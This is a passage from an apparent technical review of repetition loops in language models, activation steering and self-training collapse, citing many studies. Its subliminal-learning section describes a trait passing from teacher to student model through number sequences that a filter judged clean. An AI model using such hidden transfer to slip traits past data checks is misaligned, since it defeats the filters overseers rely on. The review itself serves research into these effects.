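where $n$ is the vocabulary size and $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace adds up, over all words, the probability of returning to the starting word after $2k$ steps, which includes going round a loop of $k$ steps twice. The denominator accounts for the number of possible paths. Under greedy decoding every word has exactly one successor, so $\zeta n=1$ and the sum can become infinite.

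Fu and colleagues derived an upper bound on $R$ that rises with inflow, and concluded that high inflow, rather than high frequency, causes repetition. They tested this by merging high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single units. In a language model trained on Wikipedia, merging lowered the share of repeated n-grams from 0.215 to 0.156 under temperature sampling. Under greedy decoding without merging, the share was 0.733.

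Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, casts doubt on the role of inflow. The study started 17 pretrained models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as context. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed a comparison with inflow, the token where most chains ended was in the top tenth for inflow. But common tokens tend to have high inflow, and when Vera Zúñiga compared each end token with 50 others of similar frequency, only one still stood out. In that comparison, the median end token was at the 32nd percentile, while chance would put it at the 50th.

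The Markov model also can't explain why loops strengthen, because it gives the next word the same probability after the first copy of a sentence as after the hundredth.

### Each repetition makes the next one more likely

Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated, even if the phrase consists of random words. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this systematically. They used a model with 750 million parameters trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and calculated the average token probability in each copy:

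$$\mathrm{TP}_n=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}p\big(x_{n,l}\mid \text{all earlier copies},\,x_{n,1},\dots,x_{n,l-1}\big).$$

$L$ is the length of the sentence, and $n=0$ is its first appearance. The experiment used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

Over 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The average probability then rose almost without interruption until it reached a ceiling. This pattern held even for the random strings, but the rise was faster and larger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Decoding for the most probable text therefore encourages loops in two ways. It favors sentences that reinforce themselves strongly, and it always repeats a sentence once another copy is the most probable continuation.

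With greedy decoding, 14.5% of the sentences in the model's continuations were duplicates. The model is very unlikely to have learned this by imitating repeated sentences, since only 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103 directly repeat the one before.

When a model samples, how long a loop lasts depends on the highest probability its tokens reach. Suppose each token in the loop has levelled off at a probability of 0.99. At a temperature of 1, the model leaves the loop after 100 tokens on average. If the remaining 1% belongs to a single other token, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of leaving to about 0.01% per token, and the loop lasts about 9,800 tokens on average. With greedy decoding, the model never leaves the loop.

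Training can also remove the effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on artificially repeated sentences, training it to halve each token's probability from one copy to the next. Afterwards the probability fell with each repetition, and duplicate sentences dropped from 14.5% to 2.85% under greedy decoding. Perplexity on human text also improved, from 25.68 to 24.33. Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood training reduced repetition too, but the self-reinforcement remained. When Xu and colleagues trained their own method on sequences of only 150 tokens, the self-reinforcement gradually returned in longer texts, which a short test would have missed.

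### How the network copies

Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads. An attention head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current position. Some of these heads are induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines as heads that make B more likely after A if B followed A earlier in the text.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains the circuit for a small two-layer model and the sequence ABCAB. An attention head in the first layer records at the position of C that the previous token was B. When the model reaches the second B, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position with this record, which holds C, and raises the probability that C comes next. Induction heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as the model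 gets much better at using its context. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

This circuit is useful when a name recurs in a long document, but it can also sustain a loop. Once a few tokens happen to repeat, the circuit raises the probability of the token that followed them last time. If the model writes that token, the matching stretch gets longer, and each complete copy adds another place to copy from.

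Removing a single attention head would probably not prevent this repetition. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which copying ability fell almost linearly as researchers removed more heads, suggesting that nearly all of them contribute to copying.

Another part of the mechanism lies in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) used four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters to generate 1,000 texts each that fell into repetition. They compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons, mostly in the last layer with a smaller cluster in the middle layers, became much more active. In the model they examined most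 closely, the activation of the strongest of these neurons kept rising as the repetition went on.

When they set these neurons to zero at the point where a text began to repeat, up to 25% of the looping texts stopped looping, or 35% with the best settings. They estimate that these neurons account for about 30% of the problem, and they leave the other 70% unexplained. Activating the neurons made normal texts loop more often. Typically, the model finished its current sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer. A general disturbance of the activations may therefore be enough to start a loop, which matters for steering vectors, since they also change activations.

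Researchers haven't settled how these neurons relate to induction heads. Hiraoka and Inui found that the neurons and heads partly shared layers in one model, but saw no strong match in two others. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites later work in which the neurons often amplify the signal from induction heads. It also describes an account in which induction heads dominate the output scores, causing the entropy of the next token to collapse. According to the survey, *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found two separate mechanisms that sustain repetition, only one of which is the copying circuit. A fix aimed at induction heads could therefore fail to stop some loops.

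### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so there is more text in which a loop can start. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. For each problem, they sampled 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

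All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and the smaller ones did so more often. The looping rate was 76% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion, both trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models showed little looping.

The comparison between teachers and students matters most for self-training. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from text written by QwQ-32B, yet it looped in 30% of its greedy responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more often than the teacher does. In one case, Pipis and colleagues had the teacher greedily continue the student's text from just before a loop, and the teacher made progress instead of getting stuck. Padarha (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, likewise found less repetition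 in a 7-billion-parameter teacher than in its smaller students.

Pipis and colleagues explain part of the gap with a simple calculation. Suppose the teacher restates a known fact with probability $p$ and takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$. The correct step is one of $n$ possibilities, and the student can't identify which one fits the context. Likelihood training then teaches the student to give probability $p$ to the restatement and $(1-p)/n$ to each possible step. With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, each step gets 0.14, so greedy decoding picks the restatement, even though the teacher takes the correct step 70% of the time. The next choice is almost the same, so the student restates the fact again.

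Pipis and colleagues reproduced this kind of loop in small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. They also found loops in the same task when every step was easy to learn. If several steps are about equally good, small errors make the model slightly prefer one of them, and it tends to choose that step again in similar situations. The self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues describe can then strengthen either kind of loop. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping in the real models, but the OpenThinker students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

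In a self-training loop, the student normally has the same size and architecture as its teacher, so it should have less trouble copying the teacher. But fine-tuning can still introduce errors, and the next model could loop more often even if the training text contains few loops.

### Repetition in the data and in the output

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models learn repetition from their training data. They used five datasets: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal texts, biomedical papers and other scientific papers. For each one, they sorted the training texts by rep-2, split them into six shards with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 from scratch on each shard. All six models then continued prompts from the same test set with greedy decoding.

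In every dataset, models trained on more repetitive shards produced more repetitive text. The output contained over 10 times as much repetition as the training data. But shards with the same rep-2 could lead to different amounts of repetition if they came from different datasets.

Sorting texts by repetition also sorts them by content, because a page full of sports results is likely to end up in a repetitive shard. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on complete datasets. During training, they hid each repeated word pair from the model's attention with a probability of 0.6. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens. The table shows rep-2 under greedy decoding.

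| Training | Wikipedia | Legal texts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Repeated pairs hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Hiding the repeated pairs had by far the largest effect. The model still had to predict the repeated words but could rely less on their earlier occurrences. The experiment therefore supports learning to copy from the context as a cause of loops more directly than it supports repeated text in the data.

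The treatment also made the models worse at predicting human text, and their perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 21.98 to 28.26. Copying helps models predict words tied to a text's topic. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrences of such words, the model gave the next occurrence a noticeably lower probability. Hiding earlier occurrences of grammatical words and set phrases made almost no difference.

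Li and colleagues also use their results to reinterpret earlier explanations. Merging all high-inflow pairs, as Fu and colleagues had done, lowered rep-2 on Wikipedia from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that also repeat lowered it to 43.6%, while affecting about a quarter as many words. Merging an equally large random selection of high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.4%. The training objective can't be the whole cause, because the models with hidden pairs also used ordinary likelihood training and repeated far less.

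Fine-tuning can increase or reduce repetition. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a rep-2 of 47.8% before fine-tuning. Training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a rep-2 of 5.5%, lowered this to 15.1%, while training it on Wikipedia sentences in the same format, with a rep-2 of 10.3%, raised it to 54.1%. A mixture of both datasets gave 41.6%. The two datasets also differ in style and content, so repetition in the training data may not explain the whole difference. In a separate comparison, repetition fell steeply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, but a model with 66 billion still repeated a lot.

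The data doesn't determine everything, though. Vera Zúñiga compared two model families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, that were trained on the same text. In six of the seven models, repeatedly choosing the most probable next token most often led to a line break. The Pythia models then kept adding line breaks, while the GPT-Neo models moved on to other tokens. This test used a context of only two tokens, and in four of six models such endpoints disappeared when the context grew to 16 tokens. Vera Zúñiga stresses that comparing finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training data.

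### How one round could raise the rate in the next

If some of the texts sampled in one round contain loops and no filter removes them, fine-tuning makes every token in those texts more probable, including the first repeated ones. These first tokens change the weights more than later tokens in the loop, which the model already predicts almost with certainty. The next model may therefore start loops more readily, which would put more loops in the samples for the following round.

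Looping texts also make up a larger share of the training tokens than of the training texts, because they often continue to the length limit. If 5% of the texts loop and run to 1,500 tokens, while the others stop after 300, the looping texts contain 21% of all tokens.

But this doesn't guarantee that loops become more common with each round, because training on the texts without loops makes the model more likely to continue normally at similar points. The rate of loops rises steadily only if something consistently biases the process towards them, such as a low temperature, an intervention that makes loops more common, or a training error that favours repetition.

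Li and colleagues found the tenfold amplification with greedy decoding, so it doesn't apply to all sampling settings. With nucleus sampling, Xu and colleagues' ordinarily trained model had a rep-4 of 1.4%, compared with 1.1% for human text, which would leave little extra repetition to pass on. None of these studies retrained a model on its own loops for several rounds. They explain how loops arise and show that training can teach or remove repetition, but they don't show that repeated self-training must end in loops.

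### Why changes show first in long texts

If loops do become more common, the change can be hard to see at first. Suppose that each token has a small probability $q$ of starting a loop that never ends. A text of $T$ tokens then contains a loop with probability

$$1-(1-q)^T.$$

With $q=0.0002$, 26% of texts with 1,500 tokens contain a loop. If one round of training doubles $q$, this rises to 45%. The effect depends strongly on the length of the text:

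| Tokens in the text | Share with a loop, $q=0.0002$ | Share with a loop, $q=0.0004$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 4% |
| 500 | 10% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 26% | 45% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 98% | almost 100% |

In a sample of 100 short answers, the doubling would mean about four loops instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. In 100 texts of 1,500 tokens, about 45 would loop instead of 26. The gap is largest at roughly 3,500 tokens, where the share of texts that loop rises from 50% to 75%. It shrinks again in much longer texts, because almost all of them loop at either rate.

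The true rate varies within a text and between prompts. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, for example, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard AIME problems and 13% of the easy ones. Comparisons between rounds should therefore use the same prompts. Dividing the number of loops by the number of tokens written before any loop began then gives an estimate of $q$, even if the texts differ in length.

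## What steering does to text and what a model learns from steered text

Steering can make a model's text more repetitive even before any retraining, because a steering vector changes the activations the model uses to compute every token. A model trained on that text may learn the repetition along with the behaviour the developer wanted.

### How a steering vector works

A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each position in the text, and every layer reads it and adds its own result. To build a steering vector, researchers usually run the model on texts that show the target behaviour ($D^+$) and on texts that don't ($D^-$), record the residual stream $h$ at one layer, and subtract the averages:

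$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x)$$

While the model writes, they add this vector to the residual stream at each position $t$:

$$h'_t=h_t+\alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ controls how far the activation moves, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour. In constant steering, $\alpha$ is the same for every token.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) computed such vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, it paired each of 20 questions with ten prompts, five that elicit the behaviour and five that elicit the opposite or a neutral answer, which gave 200 examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a classifier to separate the two sets of activations and used its weights as the direction. In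 Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this direction was nearly the same as the difference between the two sets' averages.

Steering strengths aren't comparable between papers or even between models. Herbster and colleagues scale their vector so that $\alpha=1$ covers the distance between the two averages. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) use vectors of length 1. They needed a strength of 30 to make Gemma 2 2B sound afraid, but only 2.5 to make Llama 3.1 8B sound sad.

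A strong steering vector can also weaken the other information in an activation, including what the model has computed about the question and the text so far. This happens because later layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before they use it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it. If the added vector has length 5, the original activation keeps 89% of its size after rescaling. It keeps 71% if the added vector has length 10, and 32% if it has length 30.

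### Side effects in single answers

Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths. A few traits, mostly related to formatting, kept improving with stronger steering.

On average, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. They scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The steered averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice. Steering's trait scores were slightly higher than those from prompting Llama on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Apparently, a vector can change a model's tone, such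 as by making it sound more anxious, but can't supply facts about a public figure such as Marie Curie.

A larger distance between the two averages did not make steering work better (the correlation was −0.045). More examples did seem to help. For a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples could be used at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

Eshraghi and colleagues steered more cautiously. They chose the largest strength that kept the text fluent on a separate set of prompts and rescaled each steered activation to its original length. They used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already written. Both models then answered 200 general instructions with up to 256 tokens each. Each cell in the table gives the values without intervention, with a prompt, and with constant steering.

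| Model and target | Rep-3 | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, less toxicity | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.68 | 23.0 / 23.5 / 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fear | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.91 / 0.89 / 0.62 | 23.0 / 24.1 / 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, less toxicity | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.71 | 21.4 / 21.9 / 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sadness | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.66 | 21.4 / 22.0 / 40.3 |

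Prompting barely changed any of these measures, while constant steering made the text clearly more repetitive in all four settings, despite the penalty. An average rep-3 of 0.12 is far from a token loop, but the average would also be 0.12 if one answer in nine consisted almost entirely of a repeated phrase and the others were normal. Perplexity also rose. Pure loops would lower it, so the steered text was probably odder in other ways too.

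The anti-toxicity prompt also made Gemma's answers worse, as judged by GPT-5 mini, which preferred them to answers without the prompt only 42.4% of the time. The rate for constant steering was about the same, at 43.2%. For fear, the rate was 50.3% with prompting and 38.4% with constant steering.

Much of the damage seems to come from steering tokens that don't need it. Eshraghi and colleagues developed a method that is more likely to steer a token when the recent text has fallen short of the target. It steered about half of the tokens and achieved 89–92% of the emotional change that constant steering produced. For fear in Gemma on the general instructions, rep-3 was 0.02 with this method and 0.05 when a random half of the tokens were steered.

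The length of the text also matters. Steering a random half of Gemma's tokens away from toxicity left rep-3 at 0.02, the same as without steering, in continuations of at most 64 tokens. In answers of up to 256 tokens, it raised rep-3 from 0.01 to 0.04. The two settings also differed in prompts and temperatures, but a test with short answers could easily miss this increase in repetition.

### Side effects that build up within a conversation

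Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to counteract the prompts with steering. Constant steering raised the honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, while coherence fell only from 94 to 89. The compassion score rose from 25 to 78, and coherence hardly changed. These results come from the best settings that kept coherence close to normal, so the individual answers looked fine by design.

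Herbster and colleagues measured repetition in conversations of five turns for honesty steering and ten for compassion steering, with an unsteered copy of the model playing the user. They counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and repeated sequences of four tokens. Both measures rose even without steering, since a longer conversation contains more text to match, but constant steering produced the most repetition. With compassion steering, coherence also declined over the ten turns.

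Two other methods steer a token's activation only if it is on the wrong side of a threshold. Both kept the trait and produced less repetition than constant steering.

Stronger steering also made answers longer. Under constant compassion steering, the average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once the strength reached 4, twice the chosen value. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so most of these answers must have run close to it. In a self-training loop, they would contribute nearly three times as many training tokens per answer as ordinary ones.

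An art installation tested much longer texts. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct continue Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* for 529 passages, each time reading only its own latest passages after the opening. They steered the text between calm and storm to follow the course of the novella. Another model then judged which passages were degenerate:

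| How the model wrote | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50% |
| A prompt naming the wind force | 44% |
| One steered continuation per step | 65% |
| Several steered continuations, keeping the closest match | 58% |

"Degenerate" here includes drifting into a different story and answering like a chatbot, so the figures don't measure loops alone. Incoherent language rose most when the model wrote one steered continuation per step. In one incoherent passage, the model repeats the word "sailors" over and over. But half of the passages were degenerate even without steering, so most of the problem came from using a small model and having it continue its own text at length.

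The weights never changed in this experiment, and the degeneration spread through the context. The next passage was clean 82% of the time when the ten before it were all clean, and 28% of the time when all ten were degenerate. Constantly steering away from degenerate text was no better than doing nothing, but rejecting candidates that a trained detector flagged cut the rate of degenerate passages by a factor of two to three when the model read its last 100 passages. A self-training loop usually starts each text from a fresh prompt, so degeneration can pass to later rounds only through training, not through the context.

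### A student can learn the vector itself

A model trained on steered text can learn more from it than a reader can see. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through semantically unrelated data* (2026). They prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these numbers, also developed a preference for owls.

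Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this through steering vectors. In their main experiment, the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a system prompt about loving cats, generated number sequences. They removed sequences with any apparent link to cats, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives, and trained a student, without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the rest. Across six runs, the student named cats as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

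To see what the student had learned, Blank and colleagues compared two average changes in the residual stream:

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{cat prompt},x)-h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)-h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

The first vector is the change that the cat prompt causes in the original model, and the second is the change that training causes in the student. During training, the two vectors pointed more and more in the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, rose well above the 0.1 or so found for a student trained on ordinary numbers.

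Blank and colleagues then tested whether these vectors cause the behaviour. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the prompted teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost no preference for cats. When they dropped the cat prompt and steered the original model with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ instead, a student trained on the resulting numbers acquired the preference. Undoing the student's change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the behaviour, but not all of it.

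They call the general process steering vector distillation. They showed it by steering teachers with vectors for traits such as happiness or pirate speech, and with random vectors that have no recognisable meaning. The students were again trained only on number sequences. In every case, the student's activations moved in the direction of the teacher's vector, with cosine similarity above 0.5 within the first 1,000 training steps. The student's behaviour changed noticeably only if adding the vector directly to the original model also produced a clear trait.

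### Why numbers can carry a vector

Adding a vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes about and, slightly, details such as which number comes next. A filter can remove text about the affected topics, but the small changes in the numbers remain. A student with the same original weights can predict these numbers better if its own activations move in the same direction. In one test, adding $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to the original model lowered its average loss on the teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the improvement from restoring the cat prompt. Training lowers the same loss, so it also tends to move the student along the vector.

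If this explanation is right, the effect should depend on the teacher and student being the same model. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's numbers, and the students' preference for cats rose or fell by less than four percentage points. In a self-training loop, the teacher and student share their original weights, so conditions for this transfer are unusually good.

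Transfer also depends on the training method. The main experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights, no animal preference passed to the student in any of three models. Students of steered teachers still learned the vector, but more weakly and less consistently.

The effect also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It appeared with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, where a few weights with very large gradients dominate. However, another group reported transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning the optimiser's settings, a result Blank and colleagues could not reproduce.

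### How this compares with context distillation

Context distillation has the same structure, with a prompt in place of the vector. The cat experiment is an unusual case because the text doesn't visibly contain the behaviour. According to Blank and colleagues, the cat prompt acts largely like a constant vector in the writer's activations, and the student learns that vector.

Not every prompt works this way. In a test of 16 animals, adding the vectors for frogs, giraffes, rabbits and raccoons to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never made the model prefer those animals, and training on numbers didn't transfer these preferences either. Ordinary context distillation could presumably teach a love of frogs, because the training text would mention frogs. It can also teach behaviour that depends on the situation, such as answering briefly only when a question is simple, which is hard to produce with a single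 constant vector.

For a self-training loop, the main practical difference between prompting and constant steering is the quality of the training text. Eshraghi and colleagues found far less repetition in prompted text, so context distillation would start from cleaner text.

Prompts and vectors may also behave differently when a developer applies them again after training the model on steered text. If the model has already learned to answer in two sentences, a prompt asking for two sentences changes little. A constant vector moves the activations by the same amount however much the model has already learned. But a vaguer prompt such as "be more cheerful" might also keep making the output more cheerful with each round.

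### Applying the same vector in every round

The side effects of steering could reach the next model in two ways. First, if the training text contains repetition, the next model can learn it from the text. A filter for loops would block this. Second, if the next model learns the steering vector, it may also acquire the side effects that the vector caused in the model that wrote the text, even if the text looks normal. A filter that checks only the text might not prevent that, just as removing references to cats did not prevent the preference for cats.

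The second path is plausible but unproven. Blank and colleagues did not measure whether their students became more repetitive or less coherent. Their results show that a vector can pass through filtered text, and other studies show that adding a vector damages text. Nobody seems to have tested both effects in the same model.

If the student does learn the vector, using it again in the next round adds it to a model that has already moved in that direction. Let $d_r$ be how far the trained model has moved after round $r$, with $d_0=0$. The model that writes the text for round $r$ then has a total shift of $d_{r-1}+\alpha$. Suppose that training copies a fraction $c$ of whatever shift the student doesn't yet have. For continued training, which starts from the previous round's weights, this gives

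$$d_r=d_{r-1}+c\,\alpha,$$

and for restarted training, which begins again from the original model,

$$d_r=c\,(d_{r-1}+\alpha).$$

These are two cases of the toy rule from the section on theory. The shift grows without limit in the continued loop and levels off in the restarted one. With $\alpha=1$ and $c=0.5$, the total shift during writing develops as follows:

| Round | Continued training | Restarted training |
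|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.00 |

In both loops, the model soon writes under a stronger shift than the developer chose. If the original strength was at the peak that Bas and Novak observed, every later round would be past that peak, where coherence keeps falling and the trait also weakens. The developer might not notice this after the first round, because the trained model has a shift of only 0.5 with the vector switched off, so its text may look better than the text it learned from.

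The real value of $c$ is unknown, because cosine similarity shows that the student moves in the right direction but not how far. Transfer may also depend on whether the teacher's shift comes from an added vector or from its weights. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned one teacher on 400 answers that expressed a love of cats, and its students named cats only 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data, compared with 67.7% for students of the prompted teacher. A restarted loop relies on transfer from a fine-tuned teacher to preserve what earlier rounds learned, so its shift might level off sooner than in the table.

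No published experiment appears to have sampled with the same steering vector round after round and measured how the models changed. Mitchell repeated system prompts in every round, and Roe and colleagues introduced a trait once and then sampled without an intervention. Neither tested the result of applying a fixed vector to a model that has already learned its effect.

A different form of steering might avoid the build-up. One of the two threshold methods that Herbster and colleagues tested measures an activation's position $\rho$ along the steering direction $\hat v$ and moves it to a target $s$ only if it lies below a threshold $m$:

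$$h'=\begin{cases}h+(s-\rho)\,\hat v & \text{if }\rho<m\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This rule does not change activations that are already above $m$, so the intervention weakens as training moves more of them there. Herbster and colleagues tested it only on models with fixed weights. It would work in a self-training loop only if the direction still represented the same trait after several rounds of training.

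## Experiments that retrain on unfiltered output, with and without the original data

Several groups have run the self-training loop with no steering vector, special prompt or filter. These experiments show how much the loop alone can change a model. However, most of them sample in a way that favours probable text, which is itself a consistent bias.

### The first language-model experiments

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. Then they split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. These continuations formed the training set for the next model. They ran nine rounds and repeated the experiment five times.

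The prompts came from the human-written articles in every round, which kept the loop close to human text. A model that made no errors would have reproduced the articles. Perplexity on the test articles still rose. The paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by that much, because the first model's perplexity was 34 and the plotted values run from about 35 to 60.

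A second version included a random 10% of the original data in every round. The plotted perplexities stayed between about 32 and 42, and Shumailov and colleagues call the degradation minor. But the models in this version also trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

The models generated their continuations with five-way beam search, which makes no random draws, so sampling can't have caused the random drift that the same paper analyses mathematically in this experiment. Instead, beam search consistently biased each round's training data towards text that was more probable than what people write.

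Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score the text from later rounds. A growing share of it had low perplexity, meaning that the first model assigned it high probability. There was also a growing tail of texts with very high perplexity, which the first model would almost never have produced.

The paper's examples include repetitive text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, the fifth-round model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth-round model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The paper notes that the generated datasets contained many repeated phrases, but it doesn't report rep-n or the share of looping texts for each round. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large repeated itself under beam search without any retraining, so these examples don't show how much of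 the repetition came from retraining.

To test whether repetition caused the decline, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0, which made the models choose less probable continuations to avoid repeats. Models trained on this output did even worse, with perplexity doubling compared with the original, so blocking repeats did not prevent the decline. But a penalty this strong also discourages words that a text needs to repeat, such as the name of its subject. The test therefore replaced one bias with another and doesn't rule out that repetition also does harm.

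### How quickly variety disappears

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, ran a loop for 50 rounds, long enough to see how it ended. Their data were logical expressions such as "not ( True and False )", whose correctness a program can check. They started with 10,000 different expressions that all evaluate to true. In each round, they trained a 10.6-million-parameter model from scratch and sampled 10,000 expressions from it at a temperature of 0.8. They measured variety between samples by counting the edits needed to turn one expression into another, dividing by the length of the longer one, and averaging over all pairs.

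When each round trained only on the newest expressions, the model was repeating a single expression by round 39. The number of different expressions hardly changed for about ten rounds, then dropped to around 400 by round 15 and below 10 by round 21. The edit-distance measure fell steeply from the start, so someone who only counted duplicates would have noticed the loss of diversity late.

Random drift is much too slow to explain this. With 10,000 samples per round, the formula from the theory section gives about 6,900 rounds for diversity to halve. The temperature is a better explanation. If training copies the sharpened probabilities perfectly, a temperature of 0.8 turns a 51/49 choice into 97/3 within 20 rounds. Reused random seeds, which the next section examines, are another possible cause of fast losses.

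Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured which kinds of variety disappear from ordinary English. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. The first model trained on human text, and each of the next five trained only on its predecessor's output. Every model started from the original OPT-350M.

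Besides distinct-n, the study measured syntactic diversity, the average distance between the grammatical structures of sentences, and semantic diversity, the average distance between numerical representations of their meaning. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for human text, the first model and the sixth model.

| Measure | News summaries | Scientific abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
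| Distinct-3 | 81.1 / 68.5 / 49.2 | 75.0 / 48.3 / 29.5 | 70.6 / 44.2 / 38.6 |
| Syntactic diversity | 3.17 / 1.65 / 0.82 | 4.52 / 3.80 / 4.10 | 4.84 / 4.23 / 1.96 |
| Semantic diversity | 46.6 / 47.2 / 46.6 | 40.4 / 39.4 / 37.1 | 43.7 / 41.4 / 42.5 |

Wording and sentence structure lost much more variety than meaning did. From the first model to the sixth, distinct-3 fell by 13% for stories, 28% for summaries and 39% for abstracts. Wording therefore lost the least variety in stories, although Guo, Shang and colleagues conclude that creative tasks suffer most. For wording, their conclusion holds only when model text is compared with human text, and most of that gap in the stories already existed in the first model, which had trained on human text. Syntactic diversity supports their conclusion better, since it fell by more than half for stories.

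The tasks also used different sampling settings. Summaries used a top-p of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.3, which makes the text almost deterministic, while stories used 0.9 and 0.7. Differences between the tasks' results may therefore be partly due to the sampling settings.

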